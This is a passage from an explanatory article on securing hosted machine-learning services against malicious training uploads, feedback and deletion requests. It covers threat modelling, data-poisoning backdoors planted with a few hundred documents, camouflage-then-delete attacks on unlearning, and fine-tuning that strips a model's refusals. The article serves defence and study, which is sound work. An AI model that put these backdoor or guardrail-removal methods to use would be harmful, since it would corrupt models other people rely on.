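# Securing a hosted machine-learning service that accepts training data, feedback and deletion requests from its users

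## How users can change a hosted model

In machine learning as a service, a provider trains a model and runs it on its own computers, while customers use it over a network without holding a copy. The customers may be software companies, hospitals or people with a chatbot subscription. Most of what they send has no lasting effect on the model, but many providers also let customers change it by uploading training examples, rating the model's answers or asking for data to be removed. Removal requests have a basis in law, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act both let people demand that a company erase data about them. It is harder to say what erasure should mean for a model that has already learned from the data, and there is a separate body of research on that question.

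Training data, feedback and deletion requests all let users change a model that other people may rely on. A provider that accepts them has to work out which to trust, how each could affect the model, and how to recover if it trusts the wrong one.

### Training, serving and updating

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. One recent model has 975 billion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model a batch of records and measures how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. For a language model, a record is a passage of text, and the loss is high when the model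 gave a low probability to the word that came next.

When training ends, the provider copies the weights to its servers and customers start sending inputs, called prediction queries. The server uses the weights to compute an answer but doesn't change them. A chatbot can recall something from ten minutes earlier without any change to its weights, because the software sends the earlier text along with the new message.

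A data operation is a request that can change the weights by adding training data, rating an output or removing data. It rarely takes effect immediately, because the provider collects requests and then runs a job that produces a second set of weights. A careful provider then tests the new version before sending customers' queries to it. Most defences have to run during this delay, which can be too short for anyone to review the model by hand. In Observer's *Lin Qiao's Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026), the head of Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models for businesses, describes customers who retune their models weekly, daily or even every few hours, and expects the process to be fully automated soon.

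Whether a query counts as a data operation also depends on what the provider does with it later. A question typed in January becomes a data operation if the provider stores the conversation and trains on it in the spring.

### Fine-tuning and feedback

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, each record pairs an input with the output the customer wants, and training makes that output more likely. The datasets can be very small. Google Cloud suggests hundreds to thousands of labelled examples for its Gemini models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that a job needs at least ten examples and that fifty well-made ones are a reasonable start. In a dataset of fifty, one bad record makes up 2% of the fine-tuning data.

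Training on feedback uses judgements of answers instead of examples of the wanted output. In preference tuning, each record holds two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a simple text comparison, a program, another model or a service that the customer runs. Google Cloud accepts up to 16 weighted scoring functions per job, on a scale from −1 to 1, and estimates that dozens to a few hundred prompts are often enough. Whoever writes the grader therefore decides most of what the model learns while uploading very little text, so a check limited to the uploaded file may miss that influence.

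Providers often avoid changing all the weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If a layer's weights form a table W, the customer's version of the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin tables and only they change during training. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The provider can keep one copy of the original weights and give each customer a separate add-on.

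### Unlearning

Erasing a record from the provider's database does not change a model already trained on it, because the weights keep the changes made during training. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call deletion of the stored data alone "relatively meaningless" for deep learning. That is slightly too strong, since erasure at least keeps the record out of the next training run, but it is right about the model that customers are using today.

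Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if given data had never been in its training set. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, set it out as follows. A learning algorithm A turns a training set D into a model with weights θ. Someone asks the provider to remove a part of D, the forget set D_F; what remains is the retain set D_R. An unlearning algorithm U takes the model, the training set and the forget set and returns a new model:

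θ⁻ = U(θ, D, D_F)

The unlearned model θ⁻ is judged against the model that the provider would get by running A on D_R from scratch. Training involves chance, such as the order of the records, so two such retrainings would not produce identical weights. Li and colleagues therefore ask that nobody be able to distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. They also want the method to finish within the legal time limit, keep the model accurate on the remaining data and work with models already in use. Exact unlearning meets the standard by retraining, wholly or in part, without the forget set. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate that result with less computation.

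The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set. A model with one weight is enough to show both what it does and where it goes wrong. Suppose the model estimates a parcel's delivery time in days as w times x, where x is the distance in hundreds of kilometres, and that w is 2. A customer adds a record: a parcel went 100 kilometres (x = 1) and took 3 days (y = 3). With the loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x, here (2 − 3) × 1 = −1. Training moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction, the learning rate, say 0.1:

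w = 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 2.1

The estimate for this parcel has improved from 2 days to 2.1. Now the customer asks for the record back. Gradient ascent flips the sign, so that the loss on the record goes up. At w = 2.1 the gradient is −0.9, and

w = 2.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 2.01

The result is close to the old value of 2 but not equal to it, because the backward step started from a different value of w than the forward step. A second backward step gives 1.911. The model is now worse on the deleted parcel than it was before it trained on it, and since every parcel shares the same w, its other estimates have changed too. The loss has no upper bound, so the method has no natural stopping point, and more steps push w further away.

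Training on other records between the upload and the deletion makes the reversal less accurate. Suppose the provider trained on a second parcel, which also went 100 kilometres and took 1 day. That step moves w from 2.1 to 1.99. Without the first parcel, the same training would have moved w from 2 to 1.9, so 1.9 is the target. One backward step on the first parcel gives 1.889, slightly below the target. In a real model, many later steps may have started from weights that the deleted record had already changed. The provider also does not know the target, and the sure way to find it is to retrain, which the method was meant to avoid.

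### Shared models and customer models

A bad data operation can harm one customer or many, depending on which model it changes. A shared model serves many customers, so a change caused by one affects them all. A customer model is a fine-tuned copy or add-on that serves only the customer whose data shaped it. Commercial fine-tuning generally produces customer models. At Google Cloud, for example, a supervised tuning job produces a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original ones. A company that uploads a corrupted file to such a service damages its own model but not those of other customers, who use the same original weights with different add-ons.

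Customer models can still do harm. A customer may deliberately tune a model to do what the provider forbids, and the victims are then third parties. When a training job is paused, Microsoft's service runs safety evaluations before producing a version that the customer can deploy. If a customer is a firm with a million users and retunes its model on their clicks and ratings, those users in effect share a model, even though the provider treats it as a customer model. Any of them can try to influence what the others receive.

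Most research on unlearning concerns the shared model. Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both describe one server, one model and many people who contributed data to the model or send it queries.

### Channels open in late 2026

The best-known fine-tuning service is closing. In OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the company reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its platform. OpenAI is now shutting new training down in stages:

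- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning cannot start.
- Since 2 July 2026, neither can organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers cannot create new jobs either.

Existing fine-tuned models keep answering queries until OpenAI retires their base model. That date has passed for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for removal on 23 October 2026. Those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model in the first days of January will therefore have it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown.

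Some of the same models can still be fine-tuned on other services. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and can use the resulting models until October 2027. Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, by invitation only. Google Cloud supports supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of Gemini. It also supports tuning of its Gemma 4 family, according to *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Amazon Bedrock gained reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025). AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models including Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

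Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab has opened up access to model training. In *Tinker*, the company announced in December 2025 that its training service no longer had a waiting list and offered models of up to a trillion weights. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers bring their own data, training loop, loss and rewards, and the company supplies the infrastructure. A provider in that position cannot judge an update from the data alone, because the customer's code also determines how the data changes the weights.

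Ordinary users change shared models mainly through consumer assistants. In 2025 the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all use conversations for training unless the user switched this off, and all three had buttons for rating an answer. For business customers, training on conversations was generally off by default.

Deletion is the least developed channel. Microsoft's documented controls let a customer delete only whole objects (the uploaded files, the deployment or the fine-tuned model). No large provider appears to document a service that unlearns individual records on request. To show that their setting is realistic, Fu and colleagues cite two commercial platforms, DataRobot and H2O.ai, for supporting model versioning. But versioning only lets a provider keep several models and switch between them. An unlearning service would need it, but many services that never unlearn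 anything also have it.

Customers can remove a record from a model they have fine-tuned by deleting the record from the training file, running the job again and deleting the old model. This is exact unlearning with respect to the customer's own data, and Microsoft says a training job takes minutes to hours. Microsoft and Google both let customers fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned, so removing a record from the first round means rerunning every later round too. Customers may also have several models to delete, because Microsoft keeps the three most recent versions from a finished job available for deployment and lets customers copy them elsewhere. Microsoft's service removes deployments that have been idle for 15 days, but this leaves the underlying model in place. After 6 January 2027, OpenAI customers will have no way to retrain a fine-tuned model on its service, so those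 who must remove one record will have to give up the whole model.

Attacks through uploaded training data and ratings use channels that real services offer today, even where researchers tested the attacks on their own models. Attacks on unlearning algorithms have so far targeted research prototypes. These attacks, and those that compare a model before and after unlearning, require a provider that runs an unlearning algorithm when a user requests deletion. Fu and colleagues tested an attack of the second kind on research models, mostly image classifiers, and assumed that the attacker can query both versions and see all the output probabilities. A provider that only removes deleted records and retrains on a schedule has no unlearning algorithm to attack. Deletion requests still affect its next model, however, so an attack that works by choosing which records to delete could also work there.

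## Writing down the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what a provider wants to protect, who might attack it and what each attacker can do. A provider that accepts data operations can build one in a fixed order. The provider first lists the assets, then the channels. For each channel, it records who may use it, what they control, what they see in return and whose model changes. It then lists the attackers, how much each knows about the model, and the stage at which each would act. It considers defences last, because a check that stops one attacker may do nothing against another who uses the same channel.

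Two invented services serve as examples. The first suggests tags for photos. Its 50,000 contributors have supplied 5 million tagged photos, an average of 100 each, and everyone uses the same shared model. The provider splits the photos into 20 shards of 250,000, trains a separate submodel on each shard and combines their votes to choose the tags. To remove one photo exactly, it retrains one submodel instead of all 20. It receives 10,000 deletion requests a month, or about 500 per shard if they fall evenly. The second service is a chat assistant. The public uses one shared model and rates its answers, while businesses upload files to fine-tune customer models of their own.

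### Assets and channels

Both services have five assets to protect:

- Accuracy, meaning correct tags and correct answers.
- Safety behaviour, such as the chat assistant's refusal to help with a crime.
- Contributors' privacy, including the bare fact that someone's photos were in the training set.
- Availability, which covers the computers that retrain the model as well as those that answer queries.
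- The ability to prove compliance, which a provider can lose while the model works perfectly, simply because nobody recorded which version stopped using a deleted photo.

Standard classifications divide these differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions. It counts poisoning that makes a model worse for everyone as an availability attack, although most engineers would call it a loss of accuracy. None of the four goals covers proof of compliance, so a provider that starts from the NIST list has to add it.

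The answers to the four questions about each channel aren't always obvious, as deletion at the photo service shows. Contributors can use the deletion form to remove their own photos, but the provider can't limit it to account holders, because privacy law gives people rights over data about them and a person can appear in a photo that somebody else uploaded. Whoever uses the form controls which records leave the training set and, roughly, when. They see a confirmation and, after the next update, different tags. Their requests change the model that everybody uses.

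An uploader controls the photo, its tags and the time of upload. A user who corrects a suggested tag controls only the label, though the photo may be a stranger's. In the chat assistant, a rating can affect the shared model, while a fine-tuning file changes only the uploader's customer model. Prediction queries change no weights, but they belong in the threat model because an attacker can use them to check whether an earlier upload or deletion had the intended effect.

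### Six kinds of attacker

- An anonymous user sends queries, and perhaps ratings, with no account that ties them together.
- A paying customer has a billing record, can usually upload fine-tuning data, and can query the resulting model as often as the budget allows.
- A contributor of training data controls some of the records behind a shared model and can often ask for them back later.
- A group of fake accounts is one person or organisation posing as many users.
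- An insider works for the provider or one of its suppliers and can reach stored data, training code, weights or logs directly.
- An outside observer only sends queries and wants to learn something about the training data or the model.

These are starting points, and attackers move between them. An observer who steals a password, for example, can become a contributor with a five-year history of harmless uploads. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that includes opening new accounts and taking over existing ones. It also describes commercial resellers that spread traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use harder to detect.

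An attacker can get around any per-account limit by creating fake accounts. If the photo service accepts at most 100 photos per account, one account can supply 0.002% of the training set, but 500 accounts can supply 1%. If the attacker can also predict which shard a photo will go to, those 50,000 photos could make up a fifth of a single shard. The damage would be limited because that shard's submodel has only one vote in 20, but assigning photos to shards at random takes little effort and prevents the concentration.

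Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A service that accepts uploads or learns from ratings gives its users some of that control, and the cases they document involve such services. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users had poisoned it in less than a day of conversations. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, and none of the attackers needed an insider, which is a good reason to consider anonymous users and fake accounts before more exotic attackers.

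### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's design, weights and training data. Vassilev and colleagues extend this to attackers who know about the defences and adapt to them. Few people outside the provider know this much, but testing against such an attacker shows the worst case. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers, with little or no other knowledge. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for instance, know the model's design but not its weights, or have data similar to the training set.

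Black-box access varies between services. A photo service that returns a probability for every possible tag reveals more per query than one that returns only the most likely tag. A chat service may also return the probabilities of individual words, or let users adjust how the model chooses words. "Query access" could mean any of these, so the threat model should record exactly what the service returns and what users can adjust.

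An attacker without the target's weights can work on a surrogate, a different model that resembles the target. NIST calls it a substitute model and MITRE calls it a proxy model. The attacker may train it on similar data or on answers collected from the target, or download one that is already trained. The attacker uses full access to the surrogate to design harmful records, then submits them to the real service. How well the attack carries over depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Most of this work happens on the attacker's own computer, so the provider's rate limits and query logs don't cover it.

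If the chat assistant's provider started from a model with public weights, anyone can download those weights and lacks only the changes from later training. The threat model should then assume a grey-box attacker, even though the service itself allows only queries.

*Unlearn and Burn*, a study of deletion requests designed to ruin image classifiers, compares the same kind of attack with access to the model's weights (white-box) and without it (black-box). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the white-box attack cut accuracy to 3.6% and the black-box attack to 8.5%. On ImageNet, which usually has a thousand classes, the figures were 0.4% and 1.3%. Random guessing would score about 10% and 0.1%, so the black-box attack left the model useless on both datasets. The tests covered one family of unlearning methods and no language models, but they are enough to rule out keeping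 the weights secret as the photo service's main defence.

The threat model needs separate entries for what an attacker knows and what they can control. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a black-box attacker as someone who knows nothing about the model and cannot modify its training. Read literally, this definition excludes an ordinary contributor, who may know nothing about the model but can still change it by uploading photos. NIST avoids this problem by classifying what attackers know separately from what they can do.

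A fine-tuning customer can't read the model's weights but can change them, so two sources classify this customer differently and both are correct. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a customer who can only upload data and observe outputs in the black-box category. NIST gives public fine-tuning services as an example of "model control", one of the strongest attacker capabilities it lists.

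Li, Liu and colleagues describe three other kinds of access. Someone may slip records into a customer's fine-tuning data, in which case the customer is the victim. Someone may edit weights directly, which at a hosted service usually means an insider or an intruder. Or someone may publish a harmful add-on for others to download, which is a threat only if the provider lets customers import add-ons. Their experiments also show that even without an attacker, fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The chat assistant's provider therefore has to test every customer model, including those of customers it trusts.

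### Preparation, request and observation

Liu and colleagues divide attacks on unlearning services into a training phase, an unlearning phase and a post-unlearning phase. At the photo service, an attacking contributor prepares in the first phase by uploading chosen photos before a training run. In the second, the attacker requests deletion through the form. In the third, the attacker observes the updated model by querying it and may compare its answers with ones saved earlier. In a busy service, all three phases happen at once, with one person's deletion in progress while another person's queries arrive, so the order in which the provider handles requests can affect what leaks.

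Each phase has a matching role: data contributor, requesting user or user with access to the model. One person can hold all three, and Liu and colleagues observe that attackers generally become stronger as they add roles. The scheme has no role for an insider at the provider, so the threat model needs a separate entry for one.

The combination of contributing and deleting deserves particular attention. Someone who can only contribute has to get harmful behaviour past the tests that follow training. Someone who can only delete has to choose from records that other people supplied, or invent records and hope the provider does not check. A person who can do both avoids these limits. The attacker uploads poisoned records P together with camouflage samples M, which hide the effect of P. With the clean records C, the training set is

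D = C ∪ P ∪ M

The provider trains on D, finds nothing wrong and releases the model. The attacker then asks for M back. Every record in the request is genuine, so a check that the data was in the training set will pass. Afterwards the provider has a model that behaves as if its training set had been

D \ M = C ∪ P

and the hidden behaviour appears. Exact unlearning gives no protection here, because the attacker wants precisely the model that correct retraining produces. The attacker also chooses the date and can wait until the provider's attention has moved elsewhere. Using one account for P and another for M would make the deleting account's history look clean, so the provider needs evidence that links accounts as well as evidence about individual photos.

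Liu and colleagues call this a preconditioned attack, in contrast to a direct attack, which needs no preparation. In a direct attack, the attacker typically submits data that was never in the training set, so the provider can often stop it by comparing each submitted file with its stored records. Checks made before unlearning have to be designed for one type of attack or the other, but monitoring during unlearning and repairs afterwards, such as restoring the previous model, can work against both. Published defences are incomplete, with none listed for eight of the 21 entries in Liu and colleagues' summary of threats.

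Li, Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in fine-tuning, where a defence applied in one phase rarely stopped attacks from another. A provider that only screens uploads should expect some harmful data to get through, and should also plan to test the finished model.

### Deletion requests in the NIST and MITRE classifications

The NIST taxonomy covers predictive models, such as the photo tagger, and generative ones, such as the chat assistant. It classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can do. For timing, it mainly separates training from deployment. This works well for uploads and queries, but less well for deletion requests, which users send after the model is deployed and which change its weights.

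The definition of control over training data doesn't help either, because it mentions inserting and modifying records but not removing them. The index of attacks has no class for deletion requests. The privacy chapter presents machine unlearning as a possible way to protect users whose data is in a model. A provider that copied the index as its checklist would find unlearning among the protections and could easily miss that attackers can also exploit deletion requests.

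MITRE's catalogue groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. It covers more of an ordinary break-in than NIST, which leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to traditional cybersecurity classifications. MITRE is more useful than NIST for stolen accounts and tampering inside the training system.

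MITRE has also come closer to covering deletion. An earlier version of its entry *Poison Training Data* described changes to the data or its labels. The current version covers adding, removing or modifying records, and manipulating feedback, so a harmful deletion request now fits the definition. But the entry describes attackers who get into the training system or compromise its suppliers, and does not mention users whose deletion requests the provider may be legally obliged to honour. MITRE's entry on driving up a victim's costs has a similar gap. It deals with excessive or expensive queries, but not with floods of deletion requests, which would also drive up costs by forcing repeated retraining.

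MITRE also grades techniques by maturity, which helps in deciding which threats to address first. It grades training-data poisoning and the abuse of existing accounts as "realized", meaning seen in real incidents, but membership inference only as "feasible". Each grade covers a broad technique, so the grade for poisoning is not evidence that anyone has attacked a commercial service through its deletion form.

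### The threat table for the invented services

The table combines these steps for both services. "First defence" means the check to build first, but most rows need other defences too.

| Channel | Attacker | Harm | First defence | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo uploads | Contributor or fake accounts | Poisoning or a backdoor that gives everyone wrong tags | Screen new photos and limit what linked accounts can supply | File fingerprint, account, upload time, shard, screening result |
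| Tag corrections and answer ratings | Anonymous users or fake accounts | Coordinated feedback that makes the shared model less accurate or less safe | Limit each account's influence and hold sudden shifts for review | Rating, answer rated, model version, account |
| Fine-tuning files | Paying customer, or someone who tampered with the customer's data | A customer model that has lost its refusals or contains a backdoor | Test the tuned model before the customer can deploy it | File fingerprint, settings, base model, test results |
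| Deletion of data that was never in training | Anyone who can use the form | Over-unlearning that damages the shared model | Match the request to stored records and unlearn only the stored copy | Request, matching record, decision |
| Deletion of genuine records | Contributor who planted them | Removal of camouflage samples, which exposes a backdoor | Test the model after deletion and before release | Records deleted together, linked accounts, tests of both versions |
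| Deletion through a stolen account | Outsider with a password | Loss of an innocent contributor's data | Confirm the request by a second route | Identity check and notice to the account holder |
| Deletion in bulk | Fake accounts | Forced retraining that delays other people's requests | Process requests in batches and limit retraining per shard | Arrival times, jobs run, deadlines met |
| Requests to forget a person or topic | Anonymous user or organisation | A chat assistant that can no longer answer legitimate questions | Have a person approve the scope | Approved scope and tests on related questions |
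| Queries before and after an update | Outside observer | Membership inference that reveals whose data was deleted | Return less detail and combine many deletions in one release | Release times, deletions in each release, query patterns |
| Training system and logs | Insider | Altered weights, or a false record of a deletion | Require two people to approve a release | Audit log that training staff cannot edit |

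Harmful and legitimate deletion requests arrive through the same form, and the threat model should include the consequences of confusing them. If nearly all of the photo service's 10,000 monthly requests are legitimate, a check with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly stop about 100 people a month from using what may be a legal right. Someone has to review those cases before the deadline, so even a check that looks accurate in a research paper may require dedicated reviewers.

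The evidence column can also create a privacy problem, because a provider that keeps a copy of a photo to prove it deleted the photo still has the photo. The provider can instead store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, which lets it recognise the same file later without keeping the picture. The fingerprint may still be personal data if it is stored beside the contributor's name.

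Uploads and ratings are the most urgent rows for most providers, because attackers have already used comparable channels against real systems. The photo service deletes data by retraining its submodels, so it can put off defending against over-unlearning until it considers a faster method. But it needs a defence against planted records by the time it accepts its first deletion request.

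## Screening training data that customers upload

Providers screen uploads for two separate problems. Some uploads poison a shared model, making it worse for other users, and others adapt a customer's own model for harmful use. Many services face mainly one of these problems. Microsoft states that it doesn't train shared models on customer data, so its checks deal with customers' own models. The invented photo service has a single shared model, so it needs to guard against poisoning.

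The photo service can compare a suspicious contributor with 50,000 others and exclude doubtful records. A fine-tuning customer supplies the whole file, so there is no honest majority to compare it with, and dropping records changes the product the customer is paying for.

### How few records a backdoor needs

Suppose an attacker uploads photos that all contain a yellow sticker and tags every one "bicycle", whatever else it shows. A model trained on them learns to associate the sticker with the bicycle tag. This association is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. Clean photos hardly ever contain the sticker, so training on them does little to weaken the association. The model handles ordinary photos as well as it would have without the attack, and accuracy tests miss the backdoor because no test photo contains the sticker.

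In cruder sabotage, such as making a model label every cat as a dog, the share of bad records matters a good deal because they have to outweigh thousands of correctly labeled cats. Earlier work on poisoning language model pretraining treated backdoors the same way and assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. Some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model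 write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

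The same pattern held in two further experiments. The team resumed training of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned records the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the results were similar when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A business that buys training examples from contractors therefore can't rely on a large number of clean examples to cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones.

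Researchers have not settled why dilution with clean data helps so little. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned records to learn the attack, regardless of what it trains on in between. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean data.

The team tested only simple backdoors, in models with at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the speed depended on how the team had planted it. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards.

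Even so, a percentage threshold is the wrong control for backdoors. If a provider tolerates suspicious records up to 0.1% of the training set, the allowance for the model with 13 billion weights is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, over 600 times the 250 that the attack needed. The allowance also grows whenever the provider collects more clean data, while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same. The provider should therefore limit the number of suspicious records instead, but should not treat 250 as safe. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model treat chosen phrases as negative.

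### Ordinary checks for a shared model

An attacker with three fake accounts can upload 250 poisoned photos despite the photo service's cap of 100 per account. The cap therefore has to apply to a person or organisation, so the provider needs some evidence of who is behind each upload. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card makes extra accounts harder to open, and accounts that share a card, a device or an upload schedule can share one cap. The cap should also count photos from earlier months that are still in the training set, because otherwise an attacker could accumulate poisoned photos over time without exceeding it.

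The service's 20 shards make the attack harder. If each submodel needs 250 poisoned photos of its own, and the provider assigns photos at random, the attacker needs about 50 accounts and 5,000 photos, which is still only 0.1% of the training set. The figure of 250 comes from text and may be quite wrong for photos, but the arithmetic works the same way with another number.

If a filter removes nine in ten poisoned photos, an attacker has to upload 50,000 to get 5,000 into the training set, which takes 500 accounts. Even an imperfect filter is therefore well worth running, as long as the attacker can't find out which photos pass, so the service should not tell contributors straight away whether it will train on a photo.

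Deduplication takes less computation than other filters. Comparing file fingerprints finds exact copies. Finding near-copies means comparing content, such as how many word sequences two texts share or how similar two images look when shrunk to a few pixels. Deduplication stops attacks that upload the same material repeatedly, and it keeps a picture forwarded by a thousand people from counting a thousand times. It would have caught few of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because their text differed from one document to the next.

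Outlier detection compares each record with others of its kind. The provider can use an existing model to turn each photo into a list of numbers, then flag photos whose numbers are far from those of others with the same tag. A photo of a cat tagged "bicycle" stands out this way. In a collection of text, gibberish stands out because a language model gives it a very low probability, but a poisoned record written in ordinary prose may not. Honest records often stand out too, such as photos from a country with few contributors or text in a rare language, so it is sensible to hold flagged records for review without penalising the contributor.

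A record's provenance is who sent it, when, through which channel, and where they got it. Provenance seldom proves that a record is bad, but once a record is found to be bad, the provider can use its provenance to find everything else from the same source and leave it out of the next training run. Data from a respectable source can also be bad. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

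Screening happens before training, so it can miss a backdoor that stays hidden until some of the training data is later deleted. It also doesn't cover users' ratings, which need separate limits.

### Screening a fine-tuning file

A customer who wants a harmful model may need only a handful of records. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in a January 2024 policy brief that ten harmful examples overrode many of the safety guardrails in two models, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered, so the training had apparently weakened refusal in general. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job on that service needs at least ten examples, so a cap on the number of examples low enough to stop the attack would also stop every legitimate customer.

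The provider can instead screen the file, control the training and test the result. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* documents checks before and after training for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, the service looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then sends the customer a list of the categories, asks them to fix the data and try again, and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, and their custom content filters don't affect the checks.

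Fixed thresholds can reject data that customers have good reasons to use. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation whose classifier needed violent examples. Its training job failed even though the organisation had approval to modify the content filters on deployed models. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, had removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but the file still failed Microsoft's check for violence. Some of the data came from films and television. Cohen also complained that the service didn't show which rows caused the failure.

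OpenAI's customers have reported similar problems. Two forum posts from August and October 2025, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Fine-tuning blocked*, describe files that OpenAI refused although its public moderation tool had flagged little or nothing in them. One customer had already used the same file to train GPT-3.5 without difficulty. OpenAI's error message gives two possible grounds: too many examples that break its policies, or an attempt to produce outputs that break them. A file could fail on the second ground without containing any example that breaks the policies, so the refusals may have been correct. Outsiders can't check, because only the customers and OpenAI have seen the files. But a customer who gets no explanation can't tell whether the file broke a rule or was refused by mistake, and so can't fix the problem.

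A full explanation could also help an attacker learn what the filter catches. A reasonable compromise is to tell every customer the category, give line numbers only to customers whose identity the provider has verified, and let a person decide appeals such as Ayala's.

Screening can also be too lenient, since records that look harmless individually can still weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) identifies this gap in data filtering and adds that the damage is difficult to repair afterwards, because the provider may not know which examples caused it. The provider therefore needs to test the trained model as well, even if the file passed screening.

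### Training that resists harmful records

Before that test, the provider can change the training so that harmful records have less effect. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. Before any customer arrives, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also moves the weights to a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely alter it. The gradient there is small, so a harmful record in a customer's file initially moves the weights very little.

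During fine-tuning, Antibody decides how much each record in a batch contributes to the update. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y, it compares the probability that the model gives to y with the probability it gives to a stock refusal r:

score = log( P(y | x) / P(r | x) )

Records with higher scores get larger shares of the update, and the shares in a batch add up to 1. In the simplest version of the formula, each share is proportional to the ratio inside the logarithm. For example, a batch might contain two records, one with the customer's answer to a maths question and one with a harmful answer. If the model assigns the maths answer ten times the probability of a refusal, and the harmful answer a tenth of the probability of a refusal, the maths record gets 10 / (10 + 0.1), or 99%, of the update and the harmful record gets 1%.

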